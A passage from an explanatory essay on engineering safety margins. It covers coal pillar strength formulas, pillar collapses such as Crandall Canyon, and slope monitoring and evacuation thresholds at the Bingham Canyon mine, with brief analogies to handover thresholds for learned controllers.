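The recommended factor of 1.6 also came from the record of past cases. The most densely clustered half of the standing cases had factors between 1.3 and 1.9, and Salamon proposed the middle of that range. So 1.6 summarises what successful mines were already doing. It was not derived from a tolerable level of risk, and nobody at the time could have said what risk it carried.

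The formula seems to have worked. Van der Merwe counts 23 collapses among workings mined after it came into use, compared with the 114 he would have expected without it. (*South African Coal Pillar Database* (van der Merwe, 2006) puts the expected number at 144, and the coal left underground because of the formula at around 600 million tons.) The comparison somewhat overstates the formula's benefit, because newer pillars have had less time to fail. Collapsed pillars from after 1967 had stood for 21.3 years on average, and van der Merwe asks in his slides whether there are fewer failures or whether they are "just taking longer". He had already objected in a letter, *Safety factors* (van der Merwe, 1993), that the formula's purpose was to prevent major disasters and that people should not use it to judge long-term stability.

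### One pillar, four factors

Suppose a pillar is 12 metres wide and 3 metres high, with 6-metre roadways around it, at a depth of 100 metres. The rock above exerts a pressure of 2.5 MPa. The pillar supports an area 18 metres square on a base 12 metres square, so its load is 2.5 × 18² / 12², or 5.6 MPa. By the 1967 formula its strength is 7.176 × 12^0.46 / 3^0.66, or 10.9 MPa, so the factor of safety is 1.94.

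In *Update of coal pillar strength formulae for South African coal* (2013), van der Merwe and Mathey used two methods to refit the strength formula to a database that had grown to 86 collapsed and 337 standing cases. Salamon and Munro's maximum-likelihood method gave constants of 6.613, 0.50 and −0.70. The other method, *overlap reduction*, plots the safety factors of the collapsed and standing cases as two bell-shaped curves and chooses the exponents that make the curves overlap least. It then sets k so that the collapsed cases have an average safety factor of 1. This method gave constants of 5.470, 0.80 and −1.00.

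| Strength formula | Strength of the pillar | Factor of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Salamon and Munro, 1967 | 10.9 MPa | 1.94 |
| 2013, maximum likelihood | 10.6 MPa | 1.89 |
| 2013, overlap reduction | 13.3 MPa | 2.37 |
| Bieniawski's crushing tests | 8.9 MPa | 1.59 |

The same authors fitted both 2013 formulas to the same pillars, yet the results differ by a quarter. With a required factor of 1.6, this pillar would pass under three of the formulas and narrowly fail under the fourth. As with the cart's two ratios, a required factor is meaningful only with the formula used to calculate it.

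Van der Merwe and Mathey prefer overlap reduction because maximum likelihood forces the safety factors of collapsed pillars to cluster around 1, and they see no evidence that those factors should. Miners laid out the older pillars for convenience, with no standard of stability in mind. Pillars also *scale*, meaning that coal flakes off their sides for decades, so a pillar is usually narrower when it fails than on the mine plan that supplied its width. Overlap reduction uses the same inaccurate widths but assumes less about what safety factors collapsed pillars should have. The choice of method matters less than it appears to, as long as the engineer also checks how often pillars with a given safety factor have collapsed.

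Another reason for caution is that this pillar is four times as wide as it is high. *Investigations into the Effect of Size and Width to Height Ratio* (Canbulat, 1996) lists the ranges of the 1967 data, in which none of the 27 collapsed cases had a ratio above 3.6. Pillars this squat appear only among the standing cases, which show that such pillars are strong enough but not how much stronger they are than necessary.

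### How 22,400 panels changed the risk

Engineers had long used the curve fitted to the collapsed pillars to estimate a pillar's probability of failure. Half of the collapsed pillars had safety factors below 1, so engineers took a factor of 1 to mean a 50% chance of collapse. The same curve gave a chance of 1% or less at a factor of 1.6.

Van der Merwe and Mathey call this approach fundamentally flawed in a companion study, *Probability of failure of South African coal pillars*. The curve shows how safety factors are distributed among pillars that collapsed. Mine designers need to know what share of pillars with a given safety factor collapse, which depends on how many pillars with that factor are still standing. The approach is like concluding that half of all drivers under 40 will have a fatal crash because half the drivers in fatal crashes were under 40.

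Nobody has counted the standing pillars, so van der Merwe and Mathey estimated their number from coal production. Bord-and-pillar mines had extracted about 5 billion tonnes. If that was 60% of the coal in the mined areas, 3.3 billion tonnes remained as pillars. An average pillar, 10.5 metres square and 3 metres high, holds about 500 tonnes, so the remaining coal would form 6.72 million pillars. At roughly 300 pillars to a panel, South Africa had mined about 22,400 panels. Van der Merwe and Mathey assigned 80% of these to fields with normal coal, where the database held 276 standing cases, so each recorded case represented about 65 real panels.

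The database includes nearly every collapse but only a small sample of the panels that stood, so it greatly overstates the collapse rate. Near a safety factor of 1.0, calculated with the maximum-likelihood formula, it contains 9 collapsed cases, and the curve fitted to the standing cases predicts 1.9, which would put the collapse rate at 83%. Multiplying 1.9 by 65 to correct for the undersampling gives about 124 standing panels, and 9 collapses among 133 panels is a rate of 6.8%.

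With this correction, a 1% probability of failure requires a safety factor of only 1.3 under the maximum-likelihood formula or 1.4 under the overlap-reduction formula. The two formulas now give nearly the same pillar width. At a depth of 100 metres, with the same height and roadways as before, the pillars must be 8.9 metres wide under the first and 8.5 under the second, compared with 10.2 under the 1967 formula with its factor of 1.6. Safety factors from different strength formulas are not directly comparable, but setting each one from the record of collapses leads to similar widths.

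The estimate has weak points, most of which the paper openly acknowledges. Nearly half of the samples of pillars per panel came from a single colliery. The paper adopts the 80% share "without any further justification". Because collapses are rare, the calculated risk is almost inversely proportional to the number of panels, so half as many panels would double the risk at a factor of 1.3. Below a factor of 0.6, the method gives an absurd risk of practically zero, because the database has hardly any pillars in that range and the two fitted curves are extrapolated. The method also counts a panel as a success even if miners finished it only last year.

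The 1% target is the weakest point. Van der Merwe and Mathey took it from an earlier report by Salamon and colleagues and say that it rests on opinion. If mines had designed all 22,400 panels to a 1% risk, 224 collapses would be expected, but the record has 86. Moving to the lower factors would recover more coal (about 64% of the seam in the example, up from 60%), but it would reduce the margin that has been preventing collapses. Whether that is reasonable depends, as it did at Sau Mau Ping, on whom a collapse would endanger.

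Later re-analyses have tried to account for time directly. Van der Merwe (2019), in *Coal Pillar Strength Analysis Based on Size at the Time of Failure*, repeated the fit after reducing each pillar's size at an estimated rate of scaling. *A Three-Tier Method of Stability Evaluation for Coal Mines* proposes judging a pillar by its safety factor, its probability of survival, and the date when that probability will fall to 50%.

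### Weak coal

All of this applies to what van der Merwe and Mathey call normal coal. In three other coalfields, Klip River, the Vaal Basin and the Free State, pillars collapsed at much higher safety factors. Canbulat reports an analysis from the early 1990s in which collapses had safety factors as high as 2.3 in the Vaal Basin but no higher than about 1.6 elsewhere in the country.

*Revised Strength Factor For Coal In The Vaal Basin* (Van der Merwe, 1993) tried a first remedy, lowering the constant k from 7.2 to 4.5 MPa. This would reduce the example pillar's factor of safety from 1.94 to 1.22. With more data, even refitting the formula stopped working. In 2013 the weak fields had 31 collapsed and 38 standing cases, and maximum likelihood left the two groups badly mixed, with five of the standing pillars well below a factor of 1. Overlap reduction gave absurd results, with the best fit moving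 to larger exponents as the search widened. The exponent for width reached 14, which would mean that widening a pillar by 10% makes it almost four times as strong.

Van der Merwe and Mathey suspect that pillars in these fields fail in some other way, perhaps along breaks in the coal that width and height don't account for. If so, changing the constants won't help, because the formula has the wrong inputs. It still gives a safety factor of 1.94 for a pillar in the Vaal Basin, just as the Hoek-Brown criterion gives a strength for a bench with too few joints for the criterion to apply. The Coalbrook disaster, which prompted the research, happened in the Free State, in the kind of coal that the formula describes worst.

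In *University of New South Wales Coal Pillar Strength Determinations*, Galvin, Hebblewhite and Salamon fitted the same kind of formula to 19 collapsed and 16 standing cases in Australia, where the law had required a minimum pillar width but ignored height. The Australian and South African formulas led to designs whose extraction ratios differed by less than 4%. The method therefore carried over to another continent, although it had failed in neighbouring coalfields, so distance would have been a poor guide to where the formula holds. Anyone who calibrates a controller's threshold on past runs will likewise have to decide which runs are the same kind of case.

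Galvin and colleagues also extrapolate their fitted curve far beyond its data. They list a safety factor of 2.11 as corresponding to a failure probability of one in a million, which 35 cases cannot establish. Their table also gives a one-half probability of failure at a factor of 1, an interpretation that van der Merwe and Mathey reject. Galvin and colleagues do warn that extrapolating with empirical formulas is "always fraught with danger".

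### When the load moves to the next pillar

A factor of safety describes one pillar, but when a pillar fails, its neighbours have to support the rock above it. If the four nearest shared its load equally, each would carry 25% more. A neighbour with a factor of 1.94 would drop to 1.55 and survive, but one with a factor of 1.2 would drop to 0.96, fail, and pass on an even larger load. Mining engineers call this a *cascading pillar failure*, and the worst on record happened at Coalbrook.

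A respectable average factor doesn't prevent this. Zipf, in *Toward Pillar Design to Prevent Collapse of Room-and-Pillar Mines*, points out that even a pillar with a factor of 1.5 has some chance of failing, and in a large array a failure somewhere can become nearly certain. If each of 300 pillars had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be 95%. What happens after the first failure then matters more than its probability. (Carts that share an aisle would have a small version of this problem, since one that brakes to a halt leaves less room for the one behind.)

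Whether the failure spreads depends on two stiffnesses, which Salamon compared in a criterion published in 1970. Most pillars keep some strength past their peak but lose more of it with every further millimetre of compression. The rate of this loss is the *post-failure stiffness*. As the roof sags onto the weakening pillar, more of its weight shifts to other supports, so the force on the pillar also drops with every millimetre. The rate of this drop is the *local mine stiffness*. If the force drops faster than the pillar weakens, the crushing stops by itself and resumes only when something pushes the roof down further. If the pillar weakens faster, its strength stays below the load and it collapses.

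Suppose a pillar has reached its peak strength and loses 10 meganewtons of strength with each further millimetre of compression. If the roof's force on it falls by 15 meganewtons per millimetre, the pillar can still carry the remaining load. If the force falls by only 5 meganewtons per millimetre, the load exceeds the pillar's strength by another 5 meganewtons with each millimetre.

Zipf calls the ratio of mine stiffness to the pillar's post-failure stiffness the *factor of stability*. A pillar can have a good factor of safety but a poor factor of stability. Miners reduce the mine stiffness when they widen a panel or take a larger share of the coal. In the limit, the mine stiffness reaches zero, and the rock above acts as a dead weight that keeps its full load on the pillar as it collapses.

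The pillar's own stiffness depends mostly on its shape. Zipf, in *Using a Postfailure Stability Criterion in Pillar Design*, proposes a rough line through the few measurements on full-sized coal pillars:

post-failure modulus = 437 − 1,750 / (w/h) MPa

The modulus is the change in stress per unit of further shortening, so a negative value means that the pillar weakens as it shortens. For the 12-metre pillar, with its width-to-height ratio of 4, the line gives almost exactly zero, so the pillar would keep carrying its peak load as it crushed. If the mine takes another 3 metres of coal from the roof, as Coalbrook did, the ratio falls to 2 and the modulus to −438 MPa. The factor of safety by the 1967 formula drops from 1.94 to 1.23, which an engineer would notice. But the factor of safety doesn't measure how the pillar fails, and after the cut a pillar that would have failed gently would lose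 all its strength within about ten centimetres of further compression.

Zipf presents the line as an easy-to-remember trend, not a rigorous regression, and laboratory samples reach zero only at a ratio of about 8. Engineers also cannot measure the mine stiffness directly, so they compute it by deleting a pillar from a numerical model, which usually treats the rock as unbroken, and seeing how far the roof moves. The criterion separates unstable failures, which can run away, from stable ones, but it has no term for time. An unstable failure may be a *squeeze* that takes weeks, which gives miners plenty of time to leave, or a collapse that takes seconds.

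Field evidence supports the idea that a pillar's shape matters. *Preventing Massive Pillar Collapses in Coal Mines* (Mark, Chase and Zipf) documents 13 sudden collapses in American coal mines. In every one, the pillars were at most three times as wide as they were high and had safety factors below 1.5, as calculated by a standard American design program whose factors are not comparable with the South African ones. In one West Virginia mine, 94 pillars with a factor of 1.15 and 32 larger ones with a factor of about 1.45 failed together during an idle shift, when nobody was in the mine. The air blast threw a concrete block 150 metres, and the collapse stopped when it reached pillars with a factor of 3.33.

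These 13 cases are all collapses, so they have the weakness that van der Merwe and Mathey found in the South African curve. An engineer can't use them to estimate what share of panels with slender pillars will collapse. They are better evidence about how pillars fail, because they can be compared with failures of squat pillars, which Mark and colleagues report are typically slow squeezes.

Engineers can respond in three ways. They can make the pillars squat enough, or the panels narrow enough, that an unstable failure is impossible. They can accept that a panel may collapse and surround it with very wide barrier pillars, which Mark and colleagues compare to the compartments of a submarine. Or they can extract nearly all the coal and deliberately let the roof fall behind the miners straight away. Zipf considers the second and third options the safest until better data on failing pillars exist.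 The first could yield more coal, but it relies on two stiffnesses that engineers know poorly. Barriers that hold will contain a collapse even if the engineer has misjudged the pillars inside them. The Coalbrook mine had narrowed its barriers from 24 metres to 13 over the decades, and some of them failed.

### Crandall Canyon

On 6 August 2007, pillars failed across half a mile of the Crandall Canyon coal mine in Utah and threw coal into the roadways, killing six miners. The mine had a large area of pillars of nearly equal size, with factors of safety close to 1 and no stronger row to stop a failure once it began. The design had looked acceptable because the analysis overstated the strength of the coal.

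The mine's consultants, Agapito Associates, had produced that analysis, and the operator, Genwal Resources, based its mining plan on it. The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) calls the analysis flawed and the resulting pillar dimensions unsafe in its *Crandall Canyon Accident Investigation Summary and Conclusions*. It also found that Genwal had mined coal where its approved plan prohibited mining, and no evidence that a natural earthquake had caused the collapse.

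Crandall Canyon only partly fits the slender-pillar pattern. Ten years earlier, Mark and colleagues had cautioned that coal *bumps*, violent bursts in deep mines, have different mechanics from cascading collapses and can destroy squat pillars too. Their rule about pillar width and height wasn't meant for those conditions. The equal-sized pillars and the overstated strength were dangerous under either mechanism.

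The mine also had warnings. Coal burst from the pillars on 7 and 10 March and again on 3 August. A burst in a pillar that should be stable serves as a back-analysis, indicating that the pillar is weaker or the load higher than the design assumes. Genwal did not adequately revise the plan after any of the three. MSHA concluded that the company had misled it about the extent of the 10 March burst and had failed to report the other two immediately, so MSHA was judging the design without the best evidence against it. On 16 August, while rescuers were clearing coal to reach the trapped men, another burst overwhelmed the supports they had installed and killed two mine employees and a federal inspector.

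## Bingham Canyon: slope margins backed by monitoring and evacuation triggers

At Crandall Canyon the operator had three warnings and did not adequately respond to any of them. Large open-pit mines plan from the start to rely on warnings. They design walls knowing some will fail, monitor them continuously, and decide in advance how much movement will trigger an evacuation of the whole pit. Rio Tinto's Bingham Canyon copper mine, near Salt Lake City, Utah, has published an unusual amount about how it does this. Its pit is about 1,300 metres deep and more than 3 kilometres across.

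### Why an open pit accepts some failures

A mine has to remove waste rock to reach the ore at the bottom of a pit, and flatter walls mean removing more of it. Flattening a 500-metre-high wall from 40 degrees to 39 means digging out roughly 14 million extra tonnes for every kilometre of wall. Doubling the wall's height would quadruple that amount. Bakken, Chapin and Abrahams explain in *Trigger action response plan development and optimisation at the Bingham Canyon Mine* that steep walls, complex geology and spring snowmelt make it uneconomical to eliminate all slope movement there. The company therefore accepts pit designs in which some slopes will move, provided it can manage the risk safely.

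Engineers judge pit walls at three scales. A *bench* is a single step, often about 15 metres high. An *inter-ramp slope* is a stack of benches between two haul roads, and the *overall slope* runs from the floor of the pit to its rim. The usual reference is a table in Read and Stacey's *Guidelines for Open Pit Slope Design* (2009), which gives a minimum factor of safety and a maximum probability of failure for each scale and for low, moderate and high consequences. Velarde Herencia (2024), in *Sensitivity and probabilistic slope stability analyses to understand sources of geotechnical uncertainty*, summarises its ranges for the two larger scales:

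| Slope | Minimum factor of safety | Maximum probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-ramp | 1.15 to 1.3 | 10% to 25% |
| Overall | 1.2 to 1.5 | 5% to 20% |

The stricter end of each range is for slopes whose failure would do more damage. Engineers tolerate even more risk on single benches. In *Mine slope design and the role of confidence and consequence*, Jones, Player and Sweby propose a factor of safety of only 1.1 and a failure probability of up to 50% for a bench face, if the engineers know the ground well and a failure would do little damage. Van der Merwe and Mathey used a target failure probability of 1% for coal pillars. A falling bench usually lands on the bench below, and a larger slide need not hurt anyone if people have already left.

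### What the thresholds leave out

Venter, Wesseloo and Maybee (2024), in *A formulation for optimum risk in open-pit mining*, criticise all published thresholds of this kind, including those from 2009. The numbers come from their authors' experience, with no other basis given. None of the publications explains the purpose of the thresholds, so an engineer who meets them can't tell whether the slope will be robustly stable, marginally stable or optimal for profit. The thresholds also leave out the reward for taking more risk. Wesseloo is well placed to criticise them, having co-written a 2009 summary of such guidelines for the industry project behind Read and Stacey's book.

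Salamon's factor of 1.6 for coal pillars also came from past practice, but he could at least point to a list of standing pillars. For pit slopes, Venter and colleagues want to replace the threshold with a calculation of value:

value = (1 − P) × U − λ × P × D

P is the probability of a costly failure, U is what the slope earns if it stands, and D is what a failure would cost. λ expresses the company's aversion to risk, so at λ = 2 a dollar lost counts as much as two dollars gained. Suppose a steep design would earn $100 million if it stands and has a 15% chance of failure, a flatter one would earn $80 million and has a 5% chance, and either failure would cost $60 million. At λ = 1 the steep design is worth $76 million and the flatter one $73 million. At λ = 2 the values are $67 million and $70 million, so the flatter design is the better choice.

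Venter and colleagues' formula explicitly sets the threshold for profit. They list the safety of people in the pit as a separate risk, which a mine can reduce to whatever level it wants by spending more, so the formula can't set the margin that protects people.

Sharp and Yost (2025), in *A semi-quantitative approach to pit slope design acceptance*, object to a pass-or-fail test that accepts a slope with a factor of safety of 1.30 and rejects one with 1.29, although the uncertainty in either number is far larger than the difference. They propose combining the calculated stability with other indicators, such as how similar slopes have performed, how uncertain the inputs are and how predictable a failure would be. The required rating would depend on the consequences of failure and on the mine's ability to predict and manage instability. A slope likely to give plenty of warning could then have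 a smaller margin, which is reasonable as long as the engineers are right about how it will fail.

### Letting the margin depend on knowledge

Others keep the factor of safety but require a higher one when engineers know the inputs poorly, since the same factor then carries a higher risk.

Jones and colleagues propose the following limits for overall slopes whose failure would have low consequences:

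| Confidence in the ground model | Minimum factor of safety | Maximum probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.5 | 5% |
| Medium | 1.3 | 10% |
| High | 1.2 | 20% |

The last column allows a well-understood slope four times the calculated probability of failure of a poorly understood one. There would be no reason for this if the calculation already included all the uncertainty. The difference makes more sense if the calculation leaves out some uncertainty, as Hansson argued such calculations do. A calculated 5% from a poor model may then understate the real risk, and the stricter limit compensates for this.

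*Development and application of a reliability-based approach to slope design acceptance criteria* (Gaida, Cambio and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers at Bingham Canyon score their confidence in each model behind a slope design, for each sector of the pit. They weight and combine these into an overall score, which they consider together with the business risk when deciding whether to accept a design. According to Velarde Herencia, the method identified a sector where the mine could use less conservative criteria than those of 2009 and steepen the slope.

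Combining scores can hide a weakness in one model. Suppose the models of rock type, strength and groundwater score 9, 9 and 8 out of 10, and the model of faults scores 2. With equal weights the average is 7, but if the wall is going to slide on a fault, the 2 is the score that matters. Requiring a minimum score for each model would guard against this better than averaging.

Better information can reduce how much rock a mine has to remove. In *Probabilistic pit slope stability analysis targeting a reliability-based design acceptance criteria*, Velarde and Macciotta compare two designs for the next *pushback* (the next slice off the wall) at a large South American copper mine. One follows criteria that Macciotta and colleagues proposed in 2020, which vary with uncertainty and here require a factor of safety of 1.2. The other follows the 2009 table, with a factor of 1.3. The first is one degree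 steeper and, by their estimate, avoids mining 30.6 million tonnes along 500 metres of wall. That tonnage is rough, since a simple wedge of rock between the two angles would weigh only about half as much. The steeper slope has a factor of 1.22 and a calculated failure probability of 0.6%, far below the 10% allowed.

That 0.6% depends on how well the engineers know the rock. The average strengths came from back-analysis of earlier failures, which is good evidence, but Velarde and Macciotta had no reported figures for the scatter around those averages and assumed it was small. Valdivia Paucar (2024), in *Uncertainty in Probabilistic Open Pit Slope Stability Analyses*, tested the effect of such choices on a slope modelled on one in British Columbia. Keeping the sliding surface fixed while varying the rock strength, a common way to save computing time, significantly overstated the stability.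 Adding uncertainty about the geometry raised the probability of failure, and such additions could decide whether a design was acceptable. Criteria that reward low uncertainty also give a mine a reason to report low uncertainty, so somebody other than the designer should check the estimate.

All these low factors depend on somebody watching the slope. Velarde and Macciotta say that the 2020 criteria cover only economic risk, on the assumption that mines keep people safe through separate plans for responding to slope movement. Sonnekus and Ochocinski, in *Slope stability design acceptance criteria for closure of the Victorian Latrobe Valley*, consider the 2009 table unsuitable for closed mines because nobody will be actively managing the risk. For three Australian coal pits they propose a factor of at least 1.6 where a failure could kill several people, and note that closure standards elsewhere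 typically exceed 2. Part of an operating pit's safety margin therefore depends on its radars and evacuation plan working.

### The Manefay slide

On 10 April 2013, about 145 million tons of rock and old mine waste slid into the Bingham Canyon pit. It was arguably the largest slope failure ever inside a mine. The slide began on the Manefay bed, a continuous, clay-filled fault that sloped into the pit.

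The evacuation was well timed. Krahulec writes in *Bingham Canyon’s Manefay Landslides and the Future of the Mine* that instruments showed instability from November 2012 and that the movement became more threatening early in 2013. On 10 April the movement reached about 5 centimetres a day, and the mine evacuated all its employees at 11 in the morning. That afternoon the company warned in a press release that a slide was imminent. The first slide came at 9:30 in the evening and the second about an hour and a half later, and nobody was hurt.

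The mine had also moved its mobile equipment to the far side of the pit, where it expected the machines to be safe, but the slide moved at more than 110 kilometres an hour and reached them. It damaged 3 of the mine's 13 shovels and 14 of its 100 haul trucks. Replacing all 17 damaged machines would have cost about $200 million at the prices Krahulec gives. The mine repaired some, but most were a total loss.

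Petley (2017), in *The 2013 Bingham Canyon mine failure*, summarises an explanation by Brad Ross, who led the mine's planning and geotechnical studies after the slide and wrote a book about it. The geotechnical team had a lot of experience with failures in the pit, but mostly with rock wedges and curved slides through weak ground, and they expected this one to behave similarly. Instead, a steep upper block pushed on a flatter lower block that had been holding it up. When the lower block gave way, the whole mass ran across the pit floor like a fluid.

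Engineers can express the error using the *Fahrböschung* angle, a measure of run-out. It is the slope of a straight line from the top of a slide to the far end of its debris. Manefay dropped about 900 metres and travelled about 3,000, which gives an angle of 17 degrees. A team that assumed 25 degrees, which would suit a less mobile slide, would have expected the debris to stop about a kilometre sooner.

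In terms of the cart example, the mine handed over in time but underestimated the stopping distance. A fallback is safe only if its designers understand the failure it is meant to contain, and the team didn't gain that understanding from months of accurate warnings. Ross thinks outside experts might have questioned the team's assumptions, but also that probably nobody could have foreseen how such an extreme slide would behave.

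Some evidence suggests that the size of the slide, at least, was foreseeable. In 2010 a university project using satellite radar reported that part of the slope had moved in 2008 and slowed in 2009. The mine inspected the area and installed more *prisms*, reflectors whose positions a surveying instrument can measure. Williams, Ross and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of historic InSAR monitoring data prior to the Manefay Slide*, re-analysed the satellite images with newer methods and found that by 2009 the moving area had roughly the outline of the eventual slide, including ground behind the rim of the pit that the mine's own radars covered poorly. Williams and colleagues, several of whom worked for Rio Tinto, acknowledge that this is hindsight. The newer methods did not exist in time, and a slope that had slowed down would have been hard to single out.

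Ore production resumed after 17 days, but the mine eventually had to flatten its slopes anyway. In 2015 a reappraisal of the east side of the pit led to a huge waste-removal programme that occupied nearly all the equipment. Copper output fell by almost 55% from the previous year, to its lowest level since the mine closed in 1986.

### From first movement to evacuation

A *trigger action response plan* is a mine's written list of measured thresholds and the action that each one requires. Bakken and colleagues describe the plans that Bingham Canyon was using by 2020. The mine starts with a general plan for the whole pit, which covers new or small areas of movement. When an area becomes more threatening, the engineers write a plan for that slope. Eight engineers and four technicians run the monitoring, with eleven radars that measure movement in real time and a range of other instruments. The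 plans normally have five levels, and at the lowest of them work continues as usual:

| Level | Behaviour of the slope | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Little or no movement | Work normally |
| 2 | Steady movement | Pause mining and add radar; perhaps resume under restrictions such as daylight only |
| 3 | Accelerating movement | Remove people and equipment, and isolate the area |
| 4 | Failure expected | Keep the area isolated |
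| 5 | Unexpected failure | Evacuate |

The engineers use different measurements as a slope moves through these levels.

*Displacement* is how far the slope has moved. A typical threshold is 10 to 50 millimetres, but exceeding it is only a first sign, because nobody can predict how far a given slope will move before it fails. The distance may be a few centimetres or several metres.

*Velocity* is how far the slope moves in a day, with thresholds from 2 to 20 millimetres. The engineers look at daily averages and at averages over one or two weeks, which smooth out noise from the weather and machines passing in front of the radar.

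The *velocity ratio* is the current velocity divided by an earlier one, usually from 12 or 24 hours before. It identifies acceleration at any starting speed. A slope that moves at a steady 13 millimetres a day has a ratio of 1, and if it speeds up to 18, the ratio rises to about 1.4. Ratios of 1.3 to 1.5 typically trigger a higher alert level.

*Inverse velocity* is 1 divided by the velocity, and the engineers use it to forecast when the slope will fail. They usually declare level 3 or 4 when the predicted failure is one to three days away.

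Some triggers don't involve movement. For example, 25 millimetres of rain in 24 hours typically leads to level 3 on rain-sensitive slopes. The engineers set the radar alarms to go off before movement reaches the plan's thresholds, so they have time to look at the data before they need to act. This approach works only if a slope moves measurably before it fails, which the tailings dam at Brumadinho did not.

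### Forecasting a failure with inverse velocity

Slopes often move faster and faster as they approach failure. A graph of velocity then curves upwards ever more steeply, which makes it hard to extrapolate. The graph of inverse velocity is often close to a straight line heading down to zero. Zero would mean an infinite velocity, so engineers take the point where the line reaches it as the forecast time of failure:

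time left = current inverse velocity / daily fall in inverse velocity

Suppose the radar gives these readings:

| Day | Velocity (mm per day) | Inverse velocity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 33 | 0.030 |
| 6 | 50 | 0.020 |

The inverse velocity falls by 0.005 a day. On day 6 it has 0.020 left to fall, so the forecast is that the slope will fail four days later, on day 10.

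Real slopes don't follow the line exactly. If the velocity on day 7 is 80 millimetres a day, the inverse velocity is 0.0125, below the predicted 0.015. An engineer who draws a new line through the first and last readings of the week gets 2.3 days left. One who uses only the last day, in which the inverse velocity fell by 0.0075, gets 1.7 days. With a threshold of two days, only the shorter window would trigger an evacuation.

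A short window picks up a change sooner but is more sensitive to noise, so Bingham Canyon's engineers typically compare extrapolations from 3-, 6- and 12-hour windows. They have found that slopes normally fail sooner than forecast. This error is dangerous because it makes people think they have more time than they do. Averaging more readings won't remove it if the line really does bend downwards, so the threshold has to allow for it.

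### The Jordan Slide

The Jordan Slide was a mass of broken, soil-like rock above the only road to the bottom of the pit and the mine's main source of ore. It had first moved in 2005. In the summer of 2019 radar detected faster movement in an area about 160 metres high and 140 metres wide. Closing the road early would have meant losing a lot of production, so the engineers wanted to keep it open as long as they safely could.

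The engineers first asked how long it would take to get everyone out. The operations team confirmed that it could close the road and clear the lower pit in less than three hours. Because this was so quick, the engineers moved the evacuation from level 3 to level 4, which they set to begin when the forecast time of failure was 24 hours away.

They also modelled the run-out. Even in the model's worst case, a large earth bank at the foot of the slope stopped the debris before it reached the road. The engineers decided to close the road anyway, because the model might be wrong and the slide was near.

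On 8 October about 330,000 tonnes came down in less than a minute. Everyone had left the lower pit, and the bank held all the debris. The plan had worked about as well as the mine could have hoped, but the engineers decided that the 24-hour threshold was too aggressive and changed it to 36 hours. The slope had failed earlier than every forecast, particularly those from the last 22 hours. For the last two hours there had been no usable measurements, because the slope was moving faster than the radars could track.

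Clearing the pit takes up to three hours and should be finished before the two hours without data begin, so people need at least five hours' warning. A threshold of 24 hours is 4.8 times that, and one of 36 hours is 7.2 times. Both ratios are far larger than the 1.3 factor of safety of a typical slope design, but the 24 hours are a forecast, and one slide is little evidence of how wrong the next forecast could be. Bakken and colleagues refer to the variability of slopes in general and present no calculation for the 36-hour figure, so it is best understood as a judgement. The drawback of the longer threshold is that the road may close twelve hours sooner.

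Copying these thresholds to another slope would be a mistake, even in the same pit. Bakken and colleagues give the plans for two other slopes. The Lark Quartzite is a shallow wedge that speeds up within hours of blasting or rain, and the O-Slide is a deep block that has been moving on and off since 2003.

| Trigger | Jordan Slide | Lark Quartzite | O-Slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2: velocity | 18 mm/day | 2.5 mm/day | 1.3 mm/day |
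| Level 3: velocity | 114 mm/day | 5 mm/day | 19 mm/day |
| Level 3: velocity ratio | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.5 over 48 hours |
| Level 4: forecast failure | Within 36 hours | Within 2 days | Within 7 days |

At 10 millimetres a day, work continues normally below the Jordan Slide, mining pauses at the O-Slide, and everyone leaves the area below the Lark Quartzite. The wedge can go from first movement to failure in about 12 days and may skip a level on the way, so its alarms compare velocities over only 3 and 6 hours. On the O-Slide acceleration shows up only over days or weeks. There, the engineers set the level 2 trigger low enough to leave time for repairs. After the slope accelerated in the spring of 2019, the mine stopped digging at its foot, removed weight from the top and built a supporting bank, and by July the movement was slowing. (The published O-Slide plan has a gap, however. Level 1 covers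 velocities below 0.5 millimetres a day and level 2 those above 1.3, which leaves the engineers to decide what to do in between.)

Engineers who set a handover threshold for a learned controller have a similar problem. The right value depends on how quickly a failure develops and how long the fallback needs, and both can differ between situations that produce the same reading.

The mine's later record is encouraging. In May 2021 another 19 million tonnes collapsed in what the mine calls the Leo failure. Ergun, Cambio and colleagues, in *Back-analysis of the Bingham Canyon Mine southeast wall*, report that the monitoring systems detected the movement early and that the mine predicted the collapse and evacuated safely. But these accounts come mostly from the company's own staff, and they describe slopes that failed. Bakken and colleagues mention that an early evacuation can stop production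 for days or weeks, but they don't say how often the mine has evacuated an area that then did not collapse. Without that number, it is hard to tell whether the thresholds are well chosen or merely cautious.

### Losing the radar, and stepping down

If the mine loses real-time monitoring of a moving slope, the plan goes to level 4, the same level as when the engineers expect a failure. Losing the data therefore triggers a stronger response than heavy rain or measured acceleration, which typically lead only to level 3.

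This precaution is justified even though most radar faults have nothing to do with the slope, because rapid ground movement can also interrupt the data. A radar measures movement by comparing the phase of successive echoes, and phase repeats with every wavelength. If the ground moves too far between two scans, the radar can't distinguish a large movement from a small one. That is why the measurements stopped two hours before the Jordan Slide failed. Good data are therefore most likely to disappear when the slope is most dangerous, which is when a plan that kept the last known level during a gap would fail.

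The rule would be expensive if every broken radar closed a road. The mine avoids this by requiring at least two real-time radars to cover any moving area above a working area, and the Jordan Slide plan requires three from level 3 upwards. A designer who wants a learned controller to hand over whenever a sensor drops out would need spare sensors for the same reason.

The plans also specify when engineers may lower a level. The slope must normally have moved at a constant velocity for at least 24 hours, or be clearly slowing. If it has been moving too fast for the radar, the engineers typically wait for at least 24 hours of reliable data. They can raise a level much sooner, and on the Lark Quartzite three hours of acceleration can be enough. Without this difference, crews could have to leave and return several times a day when a slope hovers around a threshold, and each return would put them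 below a slope that had just been accelerating. Rules for returning control to a learned controller need a similar delay.

However, 24 hours of steady movement do not show that a slope is safe. The Jordan Slide moved at a steady 13 millimetres a day for about a month before its final acceleration, so it would have met the constant-velocity requirement on every one of those days. The rule is defensible only because the radars keep running after people return and the mine can clear the pit again in three hours.

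## The Brumadinho dam: failure without warning in a closely monitored structure

The evacuation plans at Bingham Canyon work because its slopes move faster before they fail. Feijão Dam I, at an iron ore mine near Brumadinho in Brazil, had many of the same instruments, but it collapsed without any movement the instruments could detect.

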